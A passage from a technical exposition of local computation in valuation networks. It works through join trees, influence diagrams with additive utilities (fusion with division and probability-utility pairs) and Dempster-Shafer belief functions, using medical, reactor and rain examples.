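A doctor may want the probability of each of several diseases instead of a single decision. Fusion can find these probabilities one at a time by removing every variable except the disease in question, but this repeats much of the work for each disease. A join tree avoids the repetition by storing intermediate results.

The nodes of a join tree are sets of variables. If a variable belongs to two nodes, it must also belong to every node on the path between them. Each valuation is attached to a node for its domain, and nodes send messages to their neighbours along the links. To compute the message from a node *r* to a neighbour *s*, we combine the valuation at *r* with the messages from *r*'s other neighbours, then remove the variables that are not in *s*. The fusion algorithm is the case in which all messages are sent towards one node.

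Shenoy illustrates the method with Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's chest clinic example. A patient who has recently visited Asia is short of breath, and the possible causes include tuberculosis, lung cancer and bronchitis. The example has eight two-valued variables, so the joint table has 256 rows. Removing the other seven variables in an order chosen by one-step-look-ahead gives the marginal for tuberculosis without using any table of more than eight rows.

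One of the other variables records whether the patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer. To find its marginal as well, we need only two new messages, because we can reuse the rest. Any tree with 20 nodes has 19 links, so one marginal takes 19 messages. Sending a message in each direction along every link takes 38 messages and gives the marginals for all 20 nodes, whereas 20 separate calculations would take 380.

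The shape of the tree also affects the amount of computation. In a binary join tree, no node has more than three neighbours, so we combine valuations two at a time. Suppose four variables *K*, *L*, *M* and *N* have 2, 3, 4 and 5 values, and we want to remove *K* from tables on {*K*, *L*}, {*K*, *M*} and {*K*, *N*}. The combined table has 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 rows, and multiplying three numbers in each row takes 240 multiplications. If we first combine the tables on {*K*, *L*} and {*K*, *M*}, which takes 24 multiplications, adding the third table takes another 120, for a total of 144. We can also reuse the intermediate result for other messages. In a tree whose nodes have more neighbours, we might have to calculate it again for each message.

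A decision problem needs only the messages towards the empty set, and messages in the other direction could be misleading. For example, to find a marginal for the disease *D* in the medical problem, we would have to remove the treatment *T* while *D* was still in the table, which would let the treatment depend on a disease the physician can't see.

Once we have the optimal strategy, we can replace the decision with a table of ones and zeros that assigns the chosen act to each observation. We drop the utilities and treat *T* as a random variable. We can now remove every variable by summing, so a join tree can supply all the marginals. In the medical problem, the marginals show that the physician treats 30.75% of patients, and that about 51% of those treated do not have the pathological state.

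## Utility functions that are sums, and when division is needed

The diabetes problem has a single utility table, but a utility function is often a sum of several parts. Treating a patient may have a benefit that depends on the disease and a drawback that does not. Suppose the drawback lowers utility by 1 whenever a patient is treated. We can represent it as a second utility valuation, κ, with domain {*T*} and values κ(*t*) = −1 and κ(¬*t*) = 0. The total utility is π + κ.

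Sums are most natural when utility is proportional to money. In the reactor problem, Bielza and Shenoy measure utility in billions of dollars of profit. Total utility combines the profit from an advanced reactor, the profit from a conventional reactor, and the cost of the test. They credit Tatman and Shachter with extending influence diagrams to such sums in 1990.

### How addition breaks associativity

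The obvious rule is to add two utility valuations when combining them, and to keep multiplying whenever a probability valuation is involved. Demirer and Shenoy use this rule, which they take from *Valuation-Based Systems for Bayesian Decision Analysis*. Addition is associative and so is multiplication, but a mixture of the two is not:

(ρ ⊗ π) ⊗ κ = ρπ + κ,

ρ ⊗ (π ⊗ κ) = ρπ + ρκ.

For a treated patient with diabetes, the first line gives 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 and the second gives 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9. The second is correct, because the probability must multiply the cost as well as the benefit. The two lines agree only when the cost is zero or the probability is one.

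The combination axiom therefore fails, and the proof of the fusion algorithm fails with it, since its first step was to group the valuations freely. The correct joint valuation is the product of all the probabilities times the sum of all the utilities, which is how *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (2011) writes the target for valuation networks. If the intern tests only for glucose, the maximum expected utility is

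Σ*g* max*ₜ* Σ*d* ρ × ν × (π + κ).

Suppose we ignore the problem and use the basic fusion step. When we remove *D*, we combine ρ, ν and π into a table on {*G*, *T*}. The cost κ does not depend on *D*, so we leave it out until we remove *T*, when we add it to the table.

| | Treat, before the cost | Treat, raw cost added | Treat, correct | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 0.945 | −0.055 | 0.846 | 0.09 |
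| ¬*g* | 4.555 | 3.555 | 3.654 | 8.91 |

With the raw cost, not treating looks better even for patients with glucose, so the method's solution is to treat nobody, with a total of 9. But about 91% of patients with glucose have diabetes, and treating them is well worth a cost of 1.

The mistake is to add two numbers that are on different scales. The entry 0.945 is an expected benefit already multiplied by 0.099, the probability of glucose, while the −1 is the full cost. Multiplying the cost by 0.099 as well gives 0.945 − 0.099 = 0.846, and the correct total is 0.846 + 8.91 = 9.756. This is the 9.855 of the problem without a cost, minus 0.099, because 9.9% of patients get treatment at a cost of 1 unit each.

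The naive method makes the wrong decision over a wide range of treatment costs. For patients with glucose, treatment is worthwhile at any cost below about 8.64, but the naive method rejects it at any cost above 0.855. It also gets the value of a fixed strategy wrong. Always treating is worth 5.5 − 1 = 4.5, but the naive table gives −0.055 + 3.555 = 3.5, because it subtracts the cost once for each of the two test results. With five two-valued symptoms, it would subtract the cost 32 times.

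### Adding the utilities first

One remedy is to add all the utility valuations together before removing any variables. This leaves a single utility valuation, so the basic algorithm works again. Shenoy recommended this in 1991 but conceded that it loses any saving from keeping the utilities separate.

For the intern, the remedy doesn't enlarge any table, because π already depends on *T*. In the reactor problem, the three utility tables have 9, 6 and 2 entries, but their sum has 36. The increase is larger in longer problems. Suppose a patient makes ten visits, and at each one the intern checks whether the patient's glucose is high or normal and then decides whether to treat. Each treatment has a cost, and each normal reading at the following visit has a benefit. The utilities form 20 tables of two entries each, but their sum is a function of 20 variables, with 1,048,576 entries.

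### Fusion with division

The same 1991 paper mentions a modified fusion step that keeps the utilities separate at the price of some divisions. To remove a random variable *R*:

1. Multiply together the probability valuations that mention *R*. Call the product φ.
2. Sum *R* out of φ to get the marginal *m*, and keep *m* in the collection as a probability valuation.
3. Divide φ by *m*. The quotient is the conditional probability of *R* given the other variables in φ.
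4. Add together the utility valuations that mention *R*, multiply the sum by the quotient, and sum out *R*. The result is a new utility valuation.

If no utility valuation mentions *R*, we need only the first two steps. To remove a decision, we add the utility valuations that mention it and take the maximum.

In the glucose problem, φ is ρ ⊗ ν, and its marginal is 0.099 for glucose and 0.901 for no glucose. For a patient with glucose, the quotient is 0.09 / 0.099, or about 0.909, for diabetes and about 0.091 for no diabetes. Weighting π by the quotient and summing out *D* gives expected utilities, from which we can subtract the cost directly.

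| | Treat, before the cost | Treat, after the cost | Do not treat | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 9.545 | 8.545 | 0.909 | 0.099 |
| ¬*g* | 5.055 | 4.055 | 9.889 | 0.901 |

The intern should treat if there is glucose and not otherwise. Removing *G* recovers the marginal, 0.099 × 8.545 + 0.901 × 9.889 = 9.756.

To see why the step is correct in general, let ψ be the sum of the utility valuations that mention *R*. Let ω be the sum of the other utility valuations and χ the product of the other probability valuations. Since neither χ nor ω depends on *R*,

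Σ*ᵣ* χφ(ψ + ω) = χ(Σ*ᵣ* φψ + *m*ω) = χ*m*(Σ*ᵣ* (φ/*m*)ψ + ω).

The last expression is again a product of probabilities times a sum of utilities, so we can repeat the step for the next variable. We divide so that the separate utility ω stays unchanged.

When we maximise over a decision, the permitted order again ensures that the remaining probabilities are the same for every act. Adding ω to every option doesn't change which is best, even if ω is negative, whereas a negative factor in a utility function that is a product can. We also don't need Shenoy's assumption for the basic algorithm that a single utility valuation mentions every decision.

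Division by zero can arise only as 0/0, because the entries of φ are never negative and *m* is therefore zero only where every entry in the sum is zero. Demirer and Shenoy set 0/0 to 0. Any other number would give the same total, because the result is later multiplied by *m*, which is 0. For instance, if the glucose test always came out positive, the saved table would still name an act for a negative result, but the intern would never use it.

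The division step requires more than Shenoy and Shafer's three axioms, which provide no way to undo a combination. Shenoy adds an operation called removal to the general framework, which serves as division. Some ways of combining valuations cannot be undone. In possibility theory, for example, where we combine by taking the minimum, min(0.3, *x*) = 0.3 implies only that *x* is at least 0.3.

### When division is unnecessary

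If φ is a conditional probability table for *R*, the marginal *m* is vacuous (a table of ones), so division is unnecessary. In the reactor problem, a conventional reactor succeeds with probability 0.98, for a profit of 8, and fails with probability 0.02, for a loss of 4. No other probability table involves its outcome, so we can sum the outcome out directly to get 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 4 = 7.76.

The outcome of the advanced reactor is different, because the table of test results also depends on it. Suppose the firm has done the test and the result is excellent, which has a probability of about 0.6. Without division, removing the outcome leaves about 6.02 for building the advanced reactor. This is less than the 7.76 for the conventional design, so the firm would wrongly choose the conventional design. Dividing by the probability of the result gives 10.04, so the advanced reactor is the better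 choice.

Xu credits Shenoy with restrictions that avoid division, and adopts a version of them in which each random variable has exactly one conditional table and is conditioned only on variables that come before it. We then remove the variables in reverse order. When we reach *R*, the tables conditioned on *R* have already turned into ones, because they belong to later variables. Only the conditional for *R* itself is left.

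The ten visits meet this condition. Suppose a high reading returns to normal by the next visit with probability 0.7 if the intern treats and 0.2 if not. A normal reading stays normal with probability 0.85 if the intern treats and 0.8 if not. A normal reading at the next visit adds 10 to the utility, and treatment subtracts 1.

For a high reading at the last visit, treating is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 and not treating is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. For a normal reading, treating is worth 7.5 and not treating is worth 8. The intern should therefore treat only high readings, which makes a high reading worth 6 from then on and a normal one worth 8. At the ninth visit, a normal reading next time is worth 10 + 8 = 18 and a high one is worth 6. If the current reading is high, treating is worth 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 13.4, and not treating is worth 8.4. The same calculation works for every earlier visit.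 Each visit takes one table of eight rows and one of four, without division or the table of a million utilities.

The diabetes problem fails the condition because the intern learns *G* before *D*, but ν gives the probability of *G* given *D*. We could replace ρ and ν with tables for P(*G*) and P(*D* | *G*), and fusion would then need no division. But calculating P(*D* | *G*) from the original numbers already requires division. Demirer and Shenoy's method likewise does all its divisions in a preparatory stage, before fusion. We can avoid division altogether only when the available probabilities already condition each variable on those learned earlier.

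Division is also unnecessary when every utility valuation has *R* in its domain, or when there is only one utility valuation. The ω in the proof is then zero, so the probabilities can stay multiplied into the utility table. This is why the original diabetes problem needed no division, even though its probability tables are conditioned in the opposite direction from the one the solution needs.

### Carrying probabilities and utilities as pairs

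The naive method went wrong because, once the table held 0.945, the probability 0.099 was no longer available to weight the cost. A remedy that avoids division is to store both numbers. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, make every entry of a valuation a pair (*p*, *u*), where *p* is a probability and *u* is a utility already weighted by probability. The rule for combining two pairs is

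(*p*, *u*) ⊗ (*q*, *v*) = (*pq*, *pv* + *qu*).

We write a probability table ρ as the pair (ρ, 0) and a utility table π as the pair (1, π). When we combine two pairs, we weight each utility by the other pair's probability. To remove a random variable, we sum the first numbers and the second numbers separately.

Combining three pairs (*p*, *u*), (*q*, *v*) and (*r*, *w*) gives

(*pqr*, *qru* + *prv* + *pqw*)

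whichever two we combine first, so the rule is associative. The distributive axiom holds too. If only *q* and *v* depend on the variable *R*, then

Σ*ᵣ* (*pv* + *qu*) = *p* Σ*ᵣ* *v* + *u* Σ*ᵣ* *q*,

which is what we get by removing *R* from the second pair before combining. The formula for the second number is the same as the product rule for derivatives in calculus. In the terms of Kohlas and Wilson's construction, the pairs form a semiring, so for a fixed strategy additive utilities need no special treatment. Only the maximum falls outside it.

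For a patient with glucose who gets treatment, the pair is (0.09, 0.9) with diabetes and (0.009, 0.045) without. Adding them to remove *D* gives (0.099, 0.945). The cost is the pair (1, −1), and combining the two gives

(0.099 × 1, 0.099 × (−1) + 1 × 0.945) = (0.099, 0.846).

The pair for not treating is (0.099, 0.09), so treating is better. Without glucose, the pair is (0.901, 3.654) for treating and (0.901, 8.91) for not treating, so not treating is better. Adding the two better pairs gives (1, 9.756). The first number is 1, as it should be, because the probabilities under this strategy sum to one.

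Earlier versions of the idea did use division. In 1994 Jensen and colleagues stored a probability table and a utility table at each node of a join tree. They multiplied probabilities and added utilities, but divided the weighted utilities in each message by the corresponding probabilities after summing out variables. Dividing after the sum usually involves smaller tables than dividing before it. If the intern had to distinguish ten diseases instead of two possibilities, Shenoy's step would divide the 20 entries of a table on glucose and disease, while dividing after the sum would involve only the four entries of a table on glucose and treatment.

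Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson then treated the two tables as one object with its own combination and marginalisation. Madsen and Nilsson (2013), in *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation*, a paper from 2001, set out the rules:

(*p*, *u*) ⊗ (*q*, *v*) = (*pq*, *u* + *v*),

(*p*, *u*) becomes (Σ*ᵣ* *p*, Σ*ᵣ* *pu* / Σ*ᵣ* *p*) when we remove *R*.

In Lauritzen and Nilsson's pairs, the second number is an expected utility instead of a weighted one. The treated patient with glucose has the pair (0.099, 9.545), and subtracting the cost of 1 gives (0.099, 8.545). Multiplying the second number by the first gives 0.846, and the same multiplication converts any of these pairs into one of Mauá's.

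Madsen and Nilsson also describe a "lazy" version in which each pair is a list of probability tables and a list of utility tables. Combining two pairs just merges their lists. To remove a variable, we multiply and divide only the tables that contain it, which is Shenoy's modified fusion step in another notation.

Lauritzen and Nilsson's pairs satisfy the three axioms, except that different orders of calculation can give different utilities where the probability is zero. For example, take the pair (0, 5) and a table on *R* whose two entries are both (0.5, 2). Combining first gives (0, 7) twice, and removing *R* then gives (0, 0), since 0/0 counts as 0. Removing *R* first gives (1, 2), and combining then gives (0, 7). *The computation of first order moments on junction trees* (2012) deals with this by treating pairs as equal if their probabilities are equal and their utilities agree wherever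 the probability is positive. Mauá's version doesn't need this rule because it never divides.

### When an act changes the probabilities

In the glucose problem, both acts had the same probability as their first number, either 0.099 or 0.901, so we could compare them by their second number. If we remove a decision before something it influences, its acts may have different probabilities, and then there may be no best pair.

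Suppose a day intern decides whether to treat a patient with high glucose. A night nurse will see the new glucose level but will not know whether the patient got treatment. This violates perfect recall, so the order of removal used so far isn't available. If we try to remove the treatment while the new glucose level is still in the table, we face these pairs, with the same probabilities and cost as in the ten visits:

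| | Normal glucose | High glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | (0.7, −0.7) | (0.3, −0.3) |
| Do not treat | (0.2, 0) | (0.8, 0) |

If everything that happens later is worth *w* when glucose is normal and nothing when it is high, treating is worth 0.7*w* − 1 and not treating is worth 0.2*w*. Treating is better only if *w* is more than 2. But *w* depends on valuations that we have not yet combined with this table, including the nurse's decision, so we have to keep both rows for now.

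Mauá and colleagues solve such problems by keeping a set of tables instead of one. They discard a table only if another dominates it, meaning that the other table's probability and utility are both at least as large in every entry. This is a partial order, since neither table dominates if one has higher probabilities and the other has higher utilities.

Dominance is a safe test only if utilities are never negative. The pair (0.5, 1) dominates (0.2, 1), but if each is later combined with a utility of −10, the weighted utilities become −4 and −1, and the order reverses. Mauá and colleagues therefore rescale every utility table by subtracting *k*, the lowest utility in any table, and dividing by *K* − *k*, where *K* is the highest. If there are *n* utility tables, the original expected utility is *K* − *k* times the rescaled one, plus *nk*. In the glucose problem, *k* = −1, *K* = 10 and *n*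 = 2. The best strategy has a rescaled value of about 1.0687, so its original value is 11 × 1.0687 − 2, or 9.756. The rescaling doesn't change which strategy is best, because it scales and shifts every strategy's expected utility by the same amounts.

If no table dominates another, the number of tables to carry multiplies with every decision. Mauá and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy is NP-hard even when each variable has at most three values and the graph is almost a tree. In practice, dominance removes many candidates early. On randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ strategies, their algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method based on integer programming.

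## Belief functions as valuations

A belief function can assign some of its weight to a set of configurations without dividing it among them, whereas a probability distribution must divide all its weight among single configurations, even when the evidence does not favour one over another. Combination and marginalisation are defined differently for belief functions than for probability distributions, but they still satisfy the three axioms of local computation.

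### Mass functions, belief and plausibility

A mass function *m* for a set of variables *h* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each set of configurations of *h*. The empty set gets 0, and the numbers sum to 1. A set with positive mass is a focal set.

Suppose we want to know whether it rained last night. The variable *R* has the values *r* (rain) and ¬*r*. A neighbour reports rain, and we think there is a 0.6 probability that the neighbour is a reliable witness. If so, it rained. If not, the report tells us nothing. The mass function is therefore

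*m*({*r*}) = 0.6 and *m*({*r*, ¬*r*}) = 0.4.

The belief in a set *a* is the total mass of the focal sets inside it. The plausibility of *a* is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap it:

Bel(*a*) = Σ *m*(*b*) over all *b* ⊆ *a*,

Pl(*a*) = Σ *m*(*b*) over all *b* with *b* ∩ *a* ≠ ∅.

Rain has belief 0.6 and plausibility 1, while no rain has belief 0 and plausibility 0.4. A probability distribution with 0.6 on rain would have to put the other 0.4 on no rain, although we have no evidence against rain. If we had no evidence either way, we would use the vacuous mass function, which puts all its mass on the whole frame.

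A probability distribution is the special case in which every focal set contains a single configuration. That configuration is either in *a* or outside it, so the belief and plausibility of *a* both equal its probability.

### Dempster's rule and projection

Belief functions combine by Dempster's rule. Let *m*₁ be a mass function for *g* and *m*₂ a mass function for *h*.

1. Extend every focal set to *g* ∪ *h* by pairing its configurations with all possible values of the missing variables.
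2. Intersect each extended focal set of *m*₁ with each extended focal set of *m*₂, and give the intersection the product of the two masses.
3. Discard any mass on the empty set, and divide the remaining masses by their total, *K*.

In symbols, for every non-empty set *c*,

(*m*₁ ⊗ *m*₂)(*c*) = (1/*K*) Σ *m*₁(*a*) × *m*₂(*b*),

where the sum runs over the pairs (*a*, *b*) whose extensions intersect in *c*. The discarded mass, 1 − *K*, measures the conflict between the two mass functions. If *K* = 0, they contradict each other completely and we can't combine them.

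To remove a variable, we project every focal set by dropping that variable from each of the set's configurations. We then add the masses of any sets that have become the same.

For probability distributions, these operations are multiplication and addition, except that Dempster's rule also divides by *K*. Judea Pearl points out that combining a probability distribution with any belief function on the same frame gives another probability distribution. If the second belief function puts all its mass on one set, Dempster's rule reduces to Bayesian conditioning.

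### A worked example

Let *S* be whether the street is wet (*s*) or dry (¬*s*) this morning. We accept the rule "if it rained, the street is wet" with mass 0.9. The rule excludes only the combination of rain and a dry street, so we assign 0.9 to the set {(*r*, *s*), (¬*r*, *s*), (¬*r*, ¬*s*)} and the remaining 0.1 to the whole frame.

Extending the neighbour's {*r*} to both variables gives {(*r*, *s*), (*r*, ¬*s*)}. Dempster's rule then gives four focal sets:

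| Focal set | Mass | After removing *R* |
|---|---|---|
| {(*r*, *s*)} | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | {*s*} |
| {(*r*, *s*), (*r*, ¬*s*)} | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | {*s*, ¬*s*} |
| {(*r*, *s*), (¬*r*, *s*), (¬*r*, ¬*s*)} | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | {*s*, ¬*s*} |
| All four configurations | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | {*s*, ¬*s*} |

There is no conflict, so *K* = 1. Removing *R* leaves mass 0.54 on {*s*} and 0.06 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.46 on the whole frame of *S*.

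Now suppose a blurred photograph gives mass 0.5 to a dry street and leaves 0.5 on the whole frame. Half of the 0.54 on *s* meets the evidence for ¬*s*, which produces a conflict of 0.27. The other masses sum to 0.73:

| Focal set | Before dividing | After dividing by 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| {*s*} | 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27 | 0.370 |
| {¬*s*} | 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23 | 0.315 |
| {*s*, ¬*s*} | 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23 | 0.315 |

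A wet street now has belief 0.370 and plausibility 0.685.

This last step used only *S*. If we had kept *R*, combining the photograph with the table of four focal sets would have produced seven focal sets. In three of them, with masses 0.03, 0.18 and 0.02, the street is dry in every configuration. Projecting these three to *S* gives the same 0.23 on {¬*s*}, and the conflict is still 0.27.

We would need to keep *R* only if we wanted to ask about the rain. Removing *S* from the seven focal sets gives mass 0.452 to rain, 0.247 to no rain and 0.301 to the whole frame. The photograph is evidence about the street, but the rule also makes it evidence against the neighbour's report.

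### Why the axioms hold

The combination axiom holds because intersection and multiplication are both commutative and associative. No matter how we group three mass functions, the product *m*₁(*a*) × *m*₂(*b*) × *m*₃(*c*) is assigned to *a* ∩ *b* ∩ *c*. Normalising at an intermediate step only rescales all the masses, and the final normalisation corrects for this.

The order axiom holds because dropping variables from a set of configurations one at a time has the same effect as dropping them all at once. Every removal is a projection followed by a sum, so we can remove the variables in any order, unlike in a decision problem.

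For the distributive axiom, let *R* belong to *h* but not to *g*, and take focal sets *a* on *g* and *b* on *h*. We need to show that intersecting their extensions and then dropping *R* gives the same set as dropping *R* from *b* before intersecting. A configuration *c* of the other variables is in the first set if some value of *R* makes it consistent with both *a* and *b*. Since *a* does not involve *R*, this means that *c* is consistent with *a* and that some value of *R* makes it consistent with *b*. This is also the condition for *c* to be in the second set.

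Both calculations therefore assign each product of masses to the same set. The same products go to the empty set, so the conflict and the divisor *K* are also the same. This follows from applying the distributive law for "and" and "or", which also justifies local computation with constraints, to one pair of focal sets at a time.

Dempster's rule also has a form that looks more like multiplying probabilities. The commonality of a set, Q(*a*), is the total mass of the focal sets that contain *a*. To combine two mass functions, we can multiply their commonalities, convert the products back into masses and divide by *K*. In the last step of the example, the commonalities of {*s*}, {¬*s*} and {*s*, ¬*s*} are 1, 0.46 and 0.46 before the photograph, and the photograph's own are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The products are 0.5, 0.46 and 0.23. The last product is the unnormalised mass of the whole frame, and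 subtracting it from the other two gives 0.27 for {*s*} and 0.23 for {¬*s*}, as before.

### Why belief functions need local computation more

A joint probability table for *n* binary variables has 2ⁿ entries, one for each configuration, whereas a mass function on the same variables can have up to 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 focal sets, because it can assign mass to any non-empty set of configurations.

| Two-valued variables | Configurations | Possible focal sets |
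|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 255 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,535 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |

The communication network described earlier has 31 variables, so the number of possible focal sets has about 646 million digits. Storing only the sets with positive mass helps, since each of the network's 46 links has just two focal sets. But combining all 46 before removing any variables could require 2⁴⁶ intersections, or about 70 trillion.

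In Shenoy's model, a link with 90% reliability has mass 0.9 on the set in which its two ends agree and 0.1 on the whole frame. If two such links connect *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, removing *Y* leaves mass 0.81 on *X* and *Z* agreeing. Adding a direct 90% link between *X* and *Z* raises this to 1 − 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.981, because the ends agree if either route works. In the whole network, the two outer links are each 80% reliable, so the overall reliability cannot exceed 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The computed mass on A and B agreeing is 0.638, so the grid between the outer links connects about 99.7% of the time.

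The ship's captain example produces more varied focal sets. The arrival delay is the sum of a departure delay and a sailing delay. A loading problem, maintenance or a bad forecast can each delay departure, and bad weather or repairs at sea can each lengthen the sailing delay. Shenoy removes the seven variables other than the arrival delay one by one, and the calculation never involves more than four variables at once.

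Xu and Smets (2013), in *Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning*, solve a version in which the delay ranges from 0 to 6 days. The answer has 29 focal sets out of a possible 127, which they summarise as follows:

| Arrival delay | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 day | 0.266 | 0.791 |
| 2 or 3 days | 0.123 | 0.726 |
| 4 to 6 days | 0.009 | 0.221 |

To explain a result to users, the calculation is repeated without each piece of evidence in turn, which shows how much that piece contributes. Without the weather forecast, for example, the belief in a delay of at most one day falls from 0.266 to zero.

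### Conditional belief functions

A directed model needs a counterpart to the conditional probability table. The usual construction comes from Philippe Smets, who called it the ballooning extension, and Shenoy calls it conditional embedding.

Suppose a mass function for *Y* applies only when *X* = *x*. We replace each of its focal sets *b* with the set of all configurations of *X* and *Y* that either pair *x* with a member of *b* or give *X* some other value. The mass stays the same. The rule about rain and the wet street was an example, with *b* = {*s*} and mass 0.9. It excludes a dry street after rain but no configuration without rain.

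If we have a mass function for each value of *X*, we embed them all and combine the results by Dempster's rule. Xu gives a direct formula for the result. A joint focal set allows a set of *Y*-values with each value of *X*, and its mass is the product of the masses of those sets.

In the diabetes problem, glucose has probability 0.9 with diabetes and 0.01 without it. Embedding these conditional probabilities gives four focal sets:

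| Focal set | Mass |
|---|---|
| {(*d*, *g*), (¬*d*, *g*)} | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 |
| {(*d*, *g*), (¬*d*, ¬*g*)} | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 |
| {(*d*, ¬*g*), (¬*d*, *g*)} | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
| {(*d*, ¬*g*), (¬*d*, ¬*g*)} | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 |

Each focal set includes both *d* and ¬*d*, so removing *G* leaves a vacuous mass function for *D*. If we combine the table with the initial probability of diabetes, 0.1, only the first two sets contribute to the mass for patients with both diabetes and glucose. That mass is 0.1 × (0.009 + 0.891) = 0.09, the correct joint probability.

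The conditionals need not be probabilities. In the captain's problem, if maintenance is done before sailing, the chance of repairs at sea is between 10% and 30%. The corresponding mass function assigns 0.1 to repairs, 0.7 to no repairs and 0.2 to the whole frame.

Jiroušek, Kratochvíl and Shenoy, in *On Conditional Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2022), define a conditional for *Y* given *X* by two requirements. Removing *Y* must leave a vacuous mass function for *X*, and the conditional must be distinct from any mass function for *X* that we might combine it with. "Distinct" means, roughly, that combining the two doesn't count any evidence twice. By the distributive axiom, adding such a conditional never changes our beliefs about *X*.

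A directed belief-function model has one conditional for each variable given its parents in the graph, and combining these conditionals gives the joint mass function. This factorisation matters for representing independence. In *Independence, Conditionality and Structure of Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, Kłopotek (2017) argues that Smets's directed graphs cannot capture the independence relations of Bayesian networks, but accepts that Shenoy and Shafer's approach can represent the factors of such a network.

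A joint probability distribution always factors into a marginal and a conditional, but a joint mass function may not. Suppose a witness who is reliable half the time reports that it rained (*r*) and that the street is wet (*s*). The joint mass function assigns 0.5 to {(*r*, *s*)} and 0.5 to the whole frame, and its marginal for *R* assigns 0.5 to {*r*} and 0.5 to {*r*, ¬*r*}.

No conditional can complete the factorisation. The marginal puts half its mass on {*r*, ¬*r*}, and combining this half with a conditional leaves the conditional's focal sets unchanged, so each must be either {(*r*, *s*)} or the whole frame. But {(*r*, *s*)} contains information about *R*, which a conditional must not. The conditional's only focal set is therefore the whole frame, which makes it vacuous and unable to produce any belief in *s*.

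If we divide the commonalities anyway, we get masses of 1 on the whole frame, 0.5 on {(*r*, *s*)} and −0.5 on {(*r*, *s*), (*r*, ¬*s*)}. No body of evidence corresponds to a negative mass, but combining these masses with the marginal still recovers the original joint mass function.

### When a probability is missing

Belief functions let an analyst leave out unknown probabilities. In *Making inferences in incomplete Bayesian networks* (2023), Shenoy proposes converting the known probabilities into belief functions and omitting the rest.

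In his lecture, Shenoy uses the chest clinic example, in which tuberculosis has probability 0.05 for patients who have visited Asia and 0.01 for those who haven't. If we don't know how many patients have visited Asia, we can embed only the two conditionals. Tuberculosis then has belief 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 and plausibility 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.0595.

A Bayesian could instead try every possible proportion of visitors, which gives a probability of tuberculosis between 0.01 and 0.05. Shenoy regards these limits as incorrect because each trial assumes complete knowledge of the proportion. But if the proportion is a definite but unknown number, the overall probability must lie between them. The belief of 0.0005 is then not a useful lower bound, since every possible proportion gives a probability at least 20 times as large.

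The interval from belief to plausibility differs from the range of probabilities in a credal set, which is a set of possible probability distributions. Thierry Denœux and Shenoy warn in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) that interpreting belief and plausibility as the lowest and highest probabilities in such a set is incompatible with Dempster's rule. Smets, in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, blames most of the confusion in the literature on using the name "Dempster-Shafer theory" for several different models, one of which treats beliefs as lower probabilities.

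### Distinct evidence

Dempster's rule gives a sensible answer only if the belief functions are distinct. *On Distinct Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Shenoy, 2025, expanded from a 2023 conference paper) starts from Dempster's definition. Each mass function comes from an ordinary random variable, and each value of that variable maps to a set of configurations. For the neighbour's report, the variable is whether the neighbour is reliable. "Reliable" has probability 0.6 and maps to {*r*}, while "unreliable" has probability 0.4 and maps to {*r*, ¬*r*}. Two mass functions are distinct if their underlying variables are independent.

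Suppose a second neighbour, also 60% reliable, reports rain. If the two saw it independently, at least one is reliable with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which is what Dempster's rule gives. But if the second neighbour is only repeating the first, the correct mass is still 0.6. The rule gives 0.84 in both cases because it uses only the masses, which don't record where the evidence came from.

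Repetition is harmless when a mass function puts all its mass on a single set, because it then works like a constraint.

The same requirement applies to probabilities. The extra table in the diabetes problem violated it by repeating known information. In one of Shenoy's examples, *X* is 0 with probability 0.2 and *Y* always equals *X*. Multiplying their separate distributions gives a probability of 0.04 that both are 0, instead of the correct 0.2, because the distribution of *Y* already contains the information about *X*.

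Analysts rarely write down the random variable behind each belief function, so Shenoy suggests checking the model's conditional independence assumptions instead. *On conditional belief functions in directed graphical models in the Dempster-Shafer theory* (Jiroušek, Kratochvíl and Shenoy, 2023) gives the exact condition for combining a conditional with what we already know. For instance, a conditional for glucose given diabetes is distinct from a mass function on diabetes and blue toe if and only if the two symptoms are conditionally independent given diabetes. In the communication network, the links must fail independently, which would not hold if a storm could cut several of them at once.

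It is less clear whether embedded conditionals for different values of *X* are distinct from one another. Russell Almond, who devised the captain's problem, thought it unrealistic to assume that they are, unless the conditionals were probabilities. Shenoy replies that the conditionals describe different circumstances, so nothing is counted twice, but he doubts that separate conditionals for every set of values of *X* could be distinct.

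The assumption that the two conditionals are distinct can matter even for probabilities. In the tuberculosis example, the belief of 0.0005 comes from multiplying 0.05 by 0.01, as if whether a patient would have the disease after a trip to Asia were independent of whether that patient would have it without one. If instead anyone who would have the disease without a trip would also have it after one, the masses would be 0.01 on tuberculosis either way, 0.04 on tuberculosis only after a trip, and 0.95 on no tuberculosis either way. Belief and plausibility would then be 0.01 and 0.05, the same as the Bayesian limits. The disagreement about the missing probability therefore comes from the assumption of distinctness.

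When two pieces of evidence overlap, Shafer recommended identifying what they share and modelling it separately. Other researchers have modified Dempster's rule to allow for overlap. Shenoy agrees with Shafer, because if there were several rules, an analyst would need another rule for choosing among them.

### High conflict

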